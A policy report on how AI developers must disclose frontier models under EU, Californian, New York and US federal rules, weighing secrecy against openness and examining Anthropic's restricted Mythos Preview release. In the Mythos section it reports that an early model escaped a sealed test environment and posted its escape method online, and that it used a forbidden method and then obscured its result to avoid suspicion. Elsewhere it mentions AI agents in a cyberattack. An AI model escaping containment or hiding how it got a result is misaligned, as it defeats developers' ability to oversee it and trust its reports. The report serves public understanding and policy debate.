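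Incident rules can apply to a model the public has never seen, but their definitions are narrow. In California and New York, theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The definitions also cover actual harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

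The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face might have met neither state's definition. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and the damage appears to have been far below $1 billion, so the answer would depend on whether OpenAI's agents had deceived the company in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. The EU Code is broader. It covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, and gives the company five days to report one. It may not cover the unreleased prototype that did most of the damage, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was already a commercial product.

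The Code's five days begin when the company learns that its model was involved, so a company that is slow to recognize its own model can report late without missing the deadline. OpenAI took 12 days from the start of the agents' activity to conclude that its model was involved. New York's 72 hours can begin earlier, when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that a reportable incident has happened.

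### Planned access for partners

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of Executive Order 14409, sets out the voluntary federal scheme. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model," a model whose hacking ability exceeds a threshold set by the director of the National Security Agency. If it is, the developer can give agencies access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to other trusted partners.

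The 30 days are a maximum, so a company could take part and allow much less time. A model could also be dangerously good at biology and never meet the threshold, which concerns only cyber capabilities.

The table lists the main duties, including those that will begin in New York in January 2027.

| Rule and trigger | What the company provides | Who receives it | When | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
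| EU AI Act: training size | Notice that the model meets the systemic-risk test | European Commission | Within two weeks | The model's name, on a published list |
| EU Code: release or material change | Model Report or update | AI Office | Report by release; update within five business days of confirming it | A summary at most |
| EU Code: serious incident | Initial report | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Not normally |
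| California and New York: new or substantially modified model | Transparency report | Anyone, on the company's website | By deployment | Yes, with redactions |
| California and New York: internal use | Summary of risk assessments | State officials | Usually every three months | No |
| California: critical safety incident | Incident report | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Only in anonymized yearly totals |
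| New York: critical safety incident | Incident report | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Only in anonymized yearly totals |
| New York: developing or operating a frontier model | Company's identity, owners and contacts | Department of Financial Services | Beforehand, then every two years | A list of companies |
| Executive Order 14409: planned partner access | Access to the model, if the developer agrees | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days before partners get it | No |

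Both states also require faster notice, within 24 hours, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### A stronger setting on an existing API

Suppose a US company with $20 billion in yearly revenue sells a frontier model through an API in California, New York and the EU. It follows the EU Code and has published a transparency report on the model. In January 2027 its staff start using a new setting that gives the model extra tools, runs it many times on each problem and picks the best answer. The setting makes the model much better at hacking. In June the company adds the setting to the API without announcing it.

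From January to May, the training triggers don't require a report, because the company hasn't trained anything new and the Commission already knows about the underlying model. California and New York would probably each receive one or two summaries of the company's internal risk assessments, but these wouldn't have to name the setting or give its test scores. If the company never assessed the setting, it would have no assessment of it to summarize, although it might then be violating its own safety framework, which is an offense in both states.

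The AI Office might learn more in those months. The Code's reasons for updating a Model Report include changes in how a model is used, and this model is already on the market. The company could reply that its customers still have the old setting, so the risks it described have not changed. Even without an update, the original Model Report should have outlined how the company planned to develop the model over the following six months.

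The EU duty becomes much clearer in June. A large jump in hacking ability would probably undermine the company's earlier safety argument, so the company would have to complete a new assessment before launch. It would normally send the AI Office the updated report within five business days of confirming it. It could take up to 15 more business days if it sent an interim report and the office thought the company was acting in good faith.

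In California and New York, whether a company must disclose the setting depends on whether it makes the model a "substantially modified version." The company would argue that it doesn't, because only the software around the weights has changed. But both laws define an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system," which a critic could read as including that software. The company's position would be weaker if it had retrained the weights, though its own criteria would still decide whether the change was large enough to count as substantial.

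The executive order requires nothing of the company at any stage. The company could ask for a federal assessment, but it has no partner release planned and may see little reason to volunteer.

The company could therefore comply with the EU rules, have a plausible defense in both states and still tell the public nothing. The AI Office would have a full safety report, while state officials might have only a general summary. Something similar happened when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro without a separate safety report two months after SB 53 took effect. Whether Pro needed one depends on the same unanswered question about scaffolds.

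### Three gaps in the rules

In January 2026 Kwon and Casper compared the EU rules, the two state laws and a federal bill, and found three gaps in how they treat internal deployment.

One problem is unclear scope. California and New York expect large developers to review the risks before they use a model "extensively internally," but neither law defines "extensively." It could refer to how many employees use the model, how long they use it or how much the company relies on its work. Research and ordinary use also overlap. An engineer who writes code with a new model is both doing real work and helping to test the model, so a company could call that activity a pilot for months.

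The rules also rely on occasional checks, while internal models can change daily. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes every day and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be far more capable, although each change looked too small to report. For example, if 40 changes each raised a test score by 1%, together they would raise it by 49% (1.01^40 ≈ 1.49). A rule could prevent such gains from going unreported by requiring the company to compare each version with the last one it assessed, rather than the previous day's.

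The third gap is that regulators don't know what to ask for. New York's register will list the companies but not the models they run internally. Both states receive summaries rather than test data and have no independent way to check them. According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 leaves out the yearly outside audits that an earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required. In the EU, the detailed Model Report is due only when a model reaches the market. For a model that stays inside the company, the AI Office mainly gets a high-level description of the company's safety procedures.

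Regulators in other industries get information much earlier. Kwon and Casper point out that US nuclear inspectors work on-site with live monitoring data, and that drug companies submit trial plans before they test a product on people. Copying this for AI would take many expert staff. In a statement published with the European Commission's chapter, the experts who led its drafting called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They warned that nobody in the office had the job of tracking the frontier of AI development.

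Kwon and Casper worked from the texts of the laws when SB 53 was only weeks old and the Commission could not yet enforce the EU rules. They show how a company could avoid oversight, but not that any company has. Their point about scope also applies less to a company that already sells a closely related model in the EU, since its Model Report must cover planned improvements.

### Alleged breaches and penalties

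The best-known allegation under SB 53 concerns a model that OpenAI had announced. In February 2026, Fortune reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, about GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had rated as highly capable in cybersecurity. The group alleged that OpenAI violated SB 53 by releasing the model without safeguards that its own framework required against misaligned behavior. OpenAI denied this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

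The Midas Project could make this argument because OpenAI had published its framework and a system card for the model. Outsiders would have had no comparable documents for a model used only by staff.

No regulator appears to have announced a penalty under any of these rules by early December 2026. This is weak evidence about compliance, because the EU's enforcement powers were four months old and New York's law had not taken effect. In both states, only the attorney general can sue for these civil penalties, so a researcher who spots a missing report can complain but can't sue the company over it.

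The EU's maximum penalty is far larger than California's or New York's. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the company in the example, $1 million is 0.005% of a year's revenue. The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, which would be $600 million for this company. California's fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that failed to report an incident would break the law without risking one of those fines.

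Employees may be the most likely source of evidence about a hidden violation. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to state or federal authorities. Other staff have only California's general whistleblower protections. The RAISE Act adds no whistleblower protections.

### What the government keeps secret

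Reporting to a government doesn't ensure that anyone outside it can judge how officials respond. Under the executive order, the tests used to decide whether a model is a covered frontier model are classified. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate," and the order doesn't call for a public list of the models it has tested or designated.

Officials had until August 1, 2026, to design the voluntary scheme. They have not published the framework, and in autumn 2026 the government refused a public-records request, citing security.

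There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. If the test questions leaked, developers could train models to pass them. Detailed results could also show foreign governments and criminals which models are best at breaking into particular systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack, and governments normally classify information about weapons and weaknesses.

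These reasons for secrecy are weaker for the testing procedure itself. The public could learn, without seeing any test questions, how long a typical test lasts, which agencies take part and what happens when a model crosses the threshold. NIST showed that some openness is possible when it announced that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. Without such facts, outsiders can't tell whether the government tests most of the strongest models or only a few that companies choose to submit.

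Federal secrecy could also limit what the states learn. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. It also lets California accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal rule in place of state ones, even if the state never receives a copy. New York has a similar option but requires the company to send state officials a copy at the same time.

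### The June 2026 export controls

The US government's strongest action against a frontier model didn't depend on any of these reporting duties. The Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict foreign access to sensitive technology, to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

Under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can count as an export. An online service can't easily check every customer's nationality, which may be why Anthropic responded to a limited order by withdrawing both models from everyone.

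Officials could act this quickly because they knew the models' names and had reportedly learned of a specific weakness in the safeguards. Fable 5 was also on general sale, so many people outside Anthropic could find such weaknesses. If only staff could use a model, the government would probably have to hear about a problem from the company, an employee or a victim.

The order reportedly named two models and not their successors. The government could instead have restricted any model above a certain level of hacking ability, including models officials had never heard of. But officials would then have relied on each company to recognize that its model qualified and to say so.

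### Bills before Congress

The federal bill that Kwon and Casper examined, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025, would in principle cover unannounced models. It would require developers of very large models to take part in a Department of Energy testing program and to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. But officials would have to know which developers to ask, and the bill's ban on deploying a model without complying would apply only once the model left the developer's custody. A company could therefore use a model internally for years without the government finding out.

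Three newer proposals were before Congress in early December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to have dangerous models evaluated and blocked. None would override stronger state laws, so companies would still have to file their internal-use summaries in California and New York.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, whether or not the company announces the release. The requirement wouldn't cover a model that only staff use, and, as in California, it's unclear whether a stronger setting on an existing API would count as a new model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so its effect on unannounced models would depend heavily on what the new regulator could demand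 to see.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the most likely of the three to uncover an internal model, because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators could ask staff which models they were using instead of waiting for a launch or an incident. How much they learned would depend on whether they could see every project or only those the company showed them. Most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not start until the middle of 2028.

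## The argument that less publicity helps

Some people who are very worried about AI have argued that a company may give regulators and researchers more time to prepare by avoiding publicity. Disclosure laws rest on nearly the opposite idea, that society is safer when more people know what AI companies have built.

### Money, rivals and attackers

In February 2023, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made this argument to AI companies in *What AI companies can do today to help*, published on Cold Takes. "The fewer flashy demos and breakthrough papers a lab is putting out, the better," he wrote. He wanted the world to have more time for work on safety research, standards and security, which was at an early stage. Impressive demonstrations attract investment, and he feared that if too much money arrived too quickly, much of it would go to companies with little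 regard for the risks.

Karnofsky also doubted that excitement about AI would teach the public much about its dangers. The risks he cared about are hard to understand, and people can more easily conclude that AI is powerful and that their own side should build it first. A government that concluded this might respond to a demonstration by funding a faster national project instead of a safety regulator.

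Some people told Karnofsky that restraint was pointless because AI already attracted so much attention. He replied that media attention fades and that investment could still grow a lot. He was right about investment, since OpenAI alone raised $40 billion in March 2025.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, praised DeepMind for this kind of restraint. Writing in 2023 as So8res, he said the company had generated a lot of excitement about human-level AI between about 2013 and 2016 but had since promoted its work less. He thought the change probably hurt DeepMind's position in the race and therefore deserved credit. But he was guessing at the company's motives, and he would have preferred it to stop making AI more capable until researchers understood how to make it safe.

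Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes a similar policy. Anthropic generally did not publish research that made AI more capable, and it tried to be careful even about demonstrating new abilities. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and began offering Claude to customers only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

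The same document says that Anthropic should "sound the alarm" if it finds that nobody can make advanced AI safe. Anthropic therefore planned to say little about new abilities but publicize evidence of danger, which is difficult when one test result shows both.

Publicity can also help people who want to misuse AI. A criminal who learns that one model is far better than the others at hacking knows which company to steal from and which safeguards are worth trying to defeat. Anthropic removed details from the public version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of its safety goals, partly to avoid telling attackers about its current protections.

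Quiet deployment could give regulators more time. Suppose rivals would need 12 months to match a new capability if they knew about it and 18 months if they didn't. A company that kept quiet would delay the spread of the capability by six months, but regulators could use those months only if the company told them about it in confidence.

Karnofsky wanted governments to monitor AI projects, and he suggested that companies decide in advance whom they would notify if they built something dangerous. But he was less keen on companies trying to get governments to pay more attention to AI in general.

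A company may also keep quiet for reasons that have little to do with safety. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 essay about AI systems that rapidly improve their successors, lists several possible motives. A company might want to keep rivals from speeding up or a hostile country from stealing the model, or it might fear that its own government would slow it down or take it over. Outsiders can't tell these motives apart if the company says nothing to anyone.

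### Why knowing about rivals can be dangerous

The best-known mathematical argument for secrecy comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*. They treat AI development as a game with the following rules:

- Each team has a fixed capability, which is a random number between 0 and a maximum called µ (mu).
- Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins the race.
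- The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to its safety level. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to every team.
- A safe AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the others, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

A team can therefore make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. This matters less when µ is high, because differences in capability are then usually larger than what a team could gain by cutting safety. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team would do better if it alone changed its safety level.

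Suppose there are two teams, µ is 2 and enmity is 1. The leader's capability is 1.5 and the follower's is 1.4. If each team knows only its own capability, in equilibrium each chooses a safety level of half its capability. The leader chooses 0.75 and wins by 0.75 to 0.70, with a 25% risk of disaster.

If both teams know both capabilities, the follower can see that it would win by cutting its safety level a little. It has nothing to lose by cutting further, because it considers the leader's success as bad as a disaster. With no precautions, its score would be 1.4. The leader can stay ahead only by lowering its safety level to about 0.1, which raises the risk of disaster to 90%.

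The same knowledge would make the race safer if the follower's capability were only 0.4. The leader would know that it could take every precaution and still win, so the risk would fall from 25% to zero.

The table gives the average risk of disaster over all the capabilities that teams might have, calculated from the formulas in *Racing to the precipice*.

| Setting | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
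|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When teams' capabilities are private, mainly weak teams cut corners, so the danger is greatest when all the teams are weak, whereas with public capabilities it is greatest when the top two teams are close. In the first row, close races are common enough to make public capabilities riskier. The difference almost disappears with five teams, and public capabilities are safer than private ones when there is less enmity and µ is lower.

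The risk is never higher when developers know nobody's capabilities, including their own, than when they know some or all of them. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to that state of ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies that constantly test their models can't return to it.

This game has no regulator, and Armstrong and colleagues call information public when the competing teams have it. Their result is therefore a reason for a company to hide capabilities from rivals in some races, but not from an official who can keep them secret.

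### When openness makes a race safer

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed one of the rules. In the 2013 game the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues, who study two rival states, let luck play a part:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

The lead is the difference between the two scores, and exp is the exponential function. The number m measures how decisive the race is. A state with a lead of 0.1 has a 50% chance of winning if m is 0, 62% if m is 5, 73% if m is 10 and 99% if m is 50.

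Suppose two states are tied and one cuts its safety level by 0.1. If m is 50, that state becomes almost certain to win. If m is 5, its chance of winning rises only from 50% to 62%, and the risk of disaster if it wins rises by ten percentage points. Cutting corners is therefore much less tempting when m is 5, even for a state that knows its rival is close.

In a simulation with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, private knowledge was more dangerous than public knowledge when m was below 6, and less dangerous when m was above 6. When m was close to zero, both states took every precaution. The threshold of 6 applies only to those settings.

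Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. This is more realistic for AI, since a company that is behind can still release something dangerous. Dropping the assumption made the race riskier whether capabilities were secret or public, because each state suffered less of the harm from its own carelessness. Whether openness helped still depended mainly on how decisive the race was.

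They illustrate the effects of information with four historical cases.

| | Capabilities private | Capabilities public |
|---|---|---|
| States close together | South Africa's nuclear weapons program: lower risk | Space race: higher risk |
| States far apart | US–Soviet missile race: higher risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: lower risk |

In 1957 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages." The US Air Force already believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think credible information about the Soviet arsenal might have prevented this arms race. The Soviet Union had publicized a capability without letting anyone check it, and critics of AI hype object to the same practice.

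The space race is better evidence for Karnofsky's view. The Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957 was a genuine demonstration, and it led the US government to give new priority to a delayed program. The first American satellite followed four months later. But Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their argument, so the cases don't test it.

Nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive near the end, when researchers know what works. Leads in AI have often been short, as when Claude Opus 4.6 apparently overtook GPT-5.2 Pro after about two months. But if a leading company could use its AI to speed up its own research, a small lead might become permanent. The argument for hiding capabilities from rivals would then be strongest when the AI was most powerful and mistakes would do the most harm.

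In a plain-language summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warned against relying too heavily on any one model of a race, including their own. They also pointed out that top AI companies regularly published their capabilities while investing heavily in safety, a combination the 2013 game did not predict.

### Christiano's case for sharing test results

Paul Christiano, whose research organization then included the evaluation team that became METR, argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) for publishing test tasks, results and descriptions of what AI agents do well and badly. He thought the safety community worried too much about sharing this kind of information.

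He wrote that developers who underestimate their models are likely to take too few precautions. Even a careful company could fail if, for example, it wrongly believed that its model couldn't tell a test from real use. Governments also respond to evidence of dangerous capabilities, and clear evidence makes reckless policies harder to defend.

Christiano accepted that publishing information about AI capabilities would attract investment and help some researchers make faster progress. His "wild guess" was that the benefits were five to ten times larger than this harm. He argued that the people pushing AI forward fastest already knew what their models could do, so published results mainly informed everyone else. He also thought those people were working so hard that extra enthusiasm would add little.

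He also argued that progress made now uses up easy improvements that would otherwise come later. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow it by half a day later. He thought an extra day when AI is very powerful would be worth about two days now, so the gain would equal the loss (0.5 × 2 = 1). He considered any estimate of the later slowdown from 0 to 0.9 days reasonable. If it were 0.2 days, the gain would be worth only 0.4 of a day now, and the speedup would do harm overall.

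These numbers are one expert's judgment, and Christiano had encouraged the team to do this work. He disagrees with Karnofsky less than it seems, because Karnofsky objected mostly to demonstrations that create excitement, while Christiano wanted measurements that include a model's failures. A company could publish those measurements without staging a demonstration, although journalists might still hype a striking score.

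### Kokotajlo's change of mind

Daniel Kokotajlo used to think that openness about the most powerful AI would start an intense race, which somebody would win by cutting corners. He explained why he changed his mind in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He uses "AGI" to mean AI that is at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task.

He had come to believe that rivals would race about as hard as they could whether or not a company announced its progress. He also expected the Chinese government to find out about that progress even if it was kept secret. He noted that the Manhattan Project hid the atomic bomb from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. Secrecy meant to slow rivals could therefore fail to do so and still keep the public uninformed.

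Kokotajlo expected that in a secret project only a few dozen people would be responsible for working out whether the AI was trustworthy, and that a similarly small group would decide which of their warnings to take seriously.

He thought telling a government would not fully solve this problem. He predicted that a secretive company would inform the White House, which would hesitate to consult many outside experts for fear of leaks. A president who knew the secret might also treat a whistleblower as a traitor. The most serious objection to telling only officials is that they may come to share the company's interest in secrecy.

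Kokotajlo proposed that companies keep their models' weights secret but publish their best internal test scores once their AI reached an agreed level. They would also publish their reasons for thinking the AI was safe, and let at least 10,000 outside researchers use every internal model under close monitoring. He accepted that criminals and hostile governments would learn some things sooner, and he was not confident about the details of his proposal.

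Later events support both parts of his argument to some extent. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Both estimates came before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, so rivals were already moving quickly without that news to motivate them.

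The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI was slow to trace to its own models, showed the risk of having few people check a model. But a company can bring in more people without telling the public, since METR and government testers have already examined unreleased models.

Karnofsky's argument about money may have been stronger in 2023, when less had been invested in AI, than it was by 2026. A single announcement could still bring in new investors or alarm a government, but nobody has measured how often that happens.

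### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic tried a different combination, restricting access to its Mythos Preview model while publicizing it widely. Its staff had been using an early version since February 24, and the model had proved able to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. On April 7, shortly after a leak revealed the model's existence, Anthropic announced it and published its system card.

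Anthropic published a system card for a model it wasn't making generally available, which it had never done before. Its safety policy did not require it to restrict access. Anthropic gave access to members of Project Glasswing, a program for finding and fixing software flaws. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organizations got access.

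The card disclosed some embarrassing behavior. An early version had escaped from a sealed test environment, reached the internet and posted details of how it escaped on public websites. Another time, the model got an answer by a forbidden method and then tried to make its result look less accurate to avoid suspicion. In 2022, by contrast, Anthropic held back the first Claude without this kind of public documentation.

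### What defenders and governments gained

By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

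Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and use. Finding possible flaws was much faster than fixing them.

| Stage, as of May 22, 2026 | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws of any severity | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of those, carefully assessed by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
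| Reported high or critical flaws since patched | 75 |

The fixes were slow partly because the project was only weeks old and partly because many maintainers are volunteers, some of whom asked Anthropic to slow down. When Garrity (2026) checked again after nearly five months for *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Anthropic had 26,153 findings, and its public ledger listed 202 as fixed. That count leaves out fixes that partners made to their own products, such as Firefox.

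Restricting the model therefore gave defenders a head start, but when it ended, much of the open-source software was still unpatched. By June 12 Anthropic was publicly selling Fable 5, a version of Mythos Preview's successor with extra safeguards.

Governments gained a chance to check Anthropic's claims. The AI Security Institute had early access and had run hacking tests on AI models since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with earlier models. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

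The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-protected company. It did publish its results, with advice on basic security for organizations that had no access to the model. A confidential test would have given ministers the same scores but left those organizations without the warning.

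Access was uneven even within the US government. The OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), an AI-written incident summary, reported that the National Security Agency was using Mythos despite warnings from the Pentagon. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks, reportedly did not have access. On June 2, the day President Trump signed the executive order on voluntary testing, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organizations would join the project.

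### What independent researchers could not check

Researchers outside the program could read the system card but couldn't run the model. They also couldn't examine most of the flaws it had found, because Anthropic withheld the details under the software industry's usual 90-day delay. The delay protects users, but it meant outsiders had to take most of the early results on trust.

After Anthropic published more, new questions arose about its figures. Garrity, whose employer sells information about software flaws, compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severely. Garrity also couldn't reconcile the 421 patched findings on Anthropic's dashboard with the 202 in its ledger.

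### Was the warning marketing?

Some researchers had also accused OpenAI of a publicity stunt in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model that wrote convincing text, but withheld the full version for fear of misuse. OpenAI released the full model that November, after the feared harms had not appeared.

The security expert Bruce Schneier called Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security). He complained that journalists had repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically, and he denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun dismissed the reaction as "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could get similar results, according to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*.

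The British tests support the critics on one point. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* noted that Mythos Preview scored about the same as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 on isolated, fairly easy hacking tasks. It did better than they did on long attacks with many steps. The tests don't show whether Schneier is right about finding flaws in real software. Mozilla's results suggest that Mythos Preview was better at this than Opus 4.6, but Mozilla used the two models on different versions of Firefox.

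A warning can be both sincere and good for business. The software developer Simon Willison said calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create buzz, but he expected Anthropic's caution was justified. The independent tests make it hard to dismiss the danger as invented, although they don't support every claim Anthropic made.

### Did limited access need silence?

Anthropic's announcement can't explain how soon a strong rival appeared. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, only 16 days later, far too little time to train a frontier model from scratch. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that GPT-5.5 also beat the British institute's forecast for hacking ability, although a newer version of Mythos Preview did better still. The announcement may have influenced what rivals built afterward, but nobody has shown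 how much.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few members of a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, reportedly through a contractor. Both that article and Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) reported that they kept using it for two weeks before the story came out. Publicity may have made the model a more attractive target, but the immediate failure was in access control, and a secret model with the same contractor would have had the same weakness.

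Silence would also have been hard to maintain because the model had already leaked and more than 50 organizations were about to start using it. If Anthropic had announced nothing, the people most likely to know about Mythos Preview would have been the company's partners, some officials and anyone willing to search for the leaked information.

Anthropic needed to keep only the unpatched flaws secret, and it could withhold those while publishing the model's scores. It has kept this arrangement since. In November 2026 it released Mythos 5.2 to approved organizations and Fable 5.2 to the public, with one system card covering both.

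Openness may be unusually helpful for hacking capabilities because a general warning helps defenders. A company that hears about a model like Mythos Preview can update its software and watch its networks more closely. If a model became very good at designing viruses, most people could do little with a similar warning, while a would-be attacker would learn that such a model existed. The developer would then have a stronger reason to stay silent in public, and showing the full results to officials and vetted biologists would matter more.
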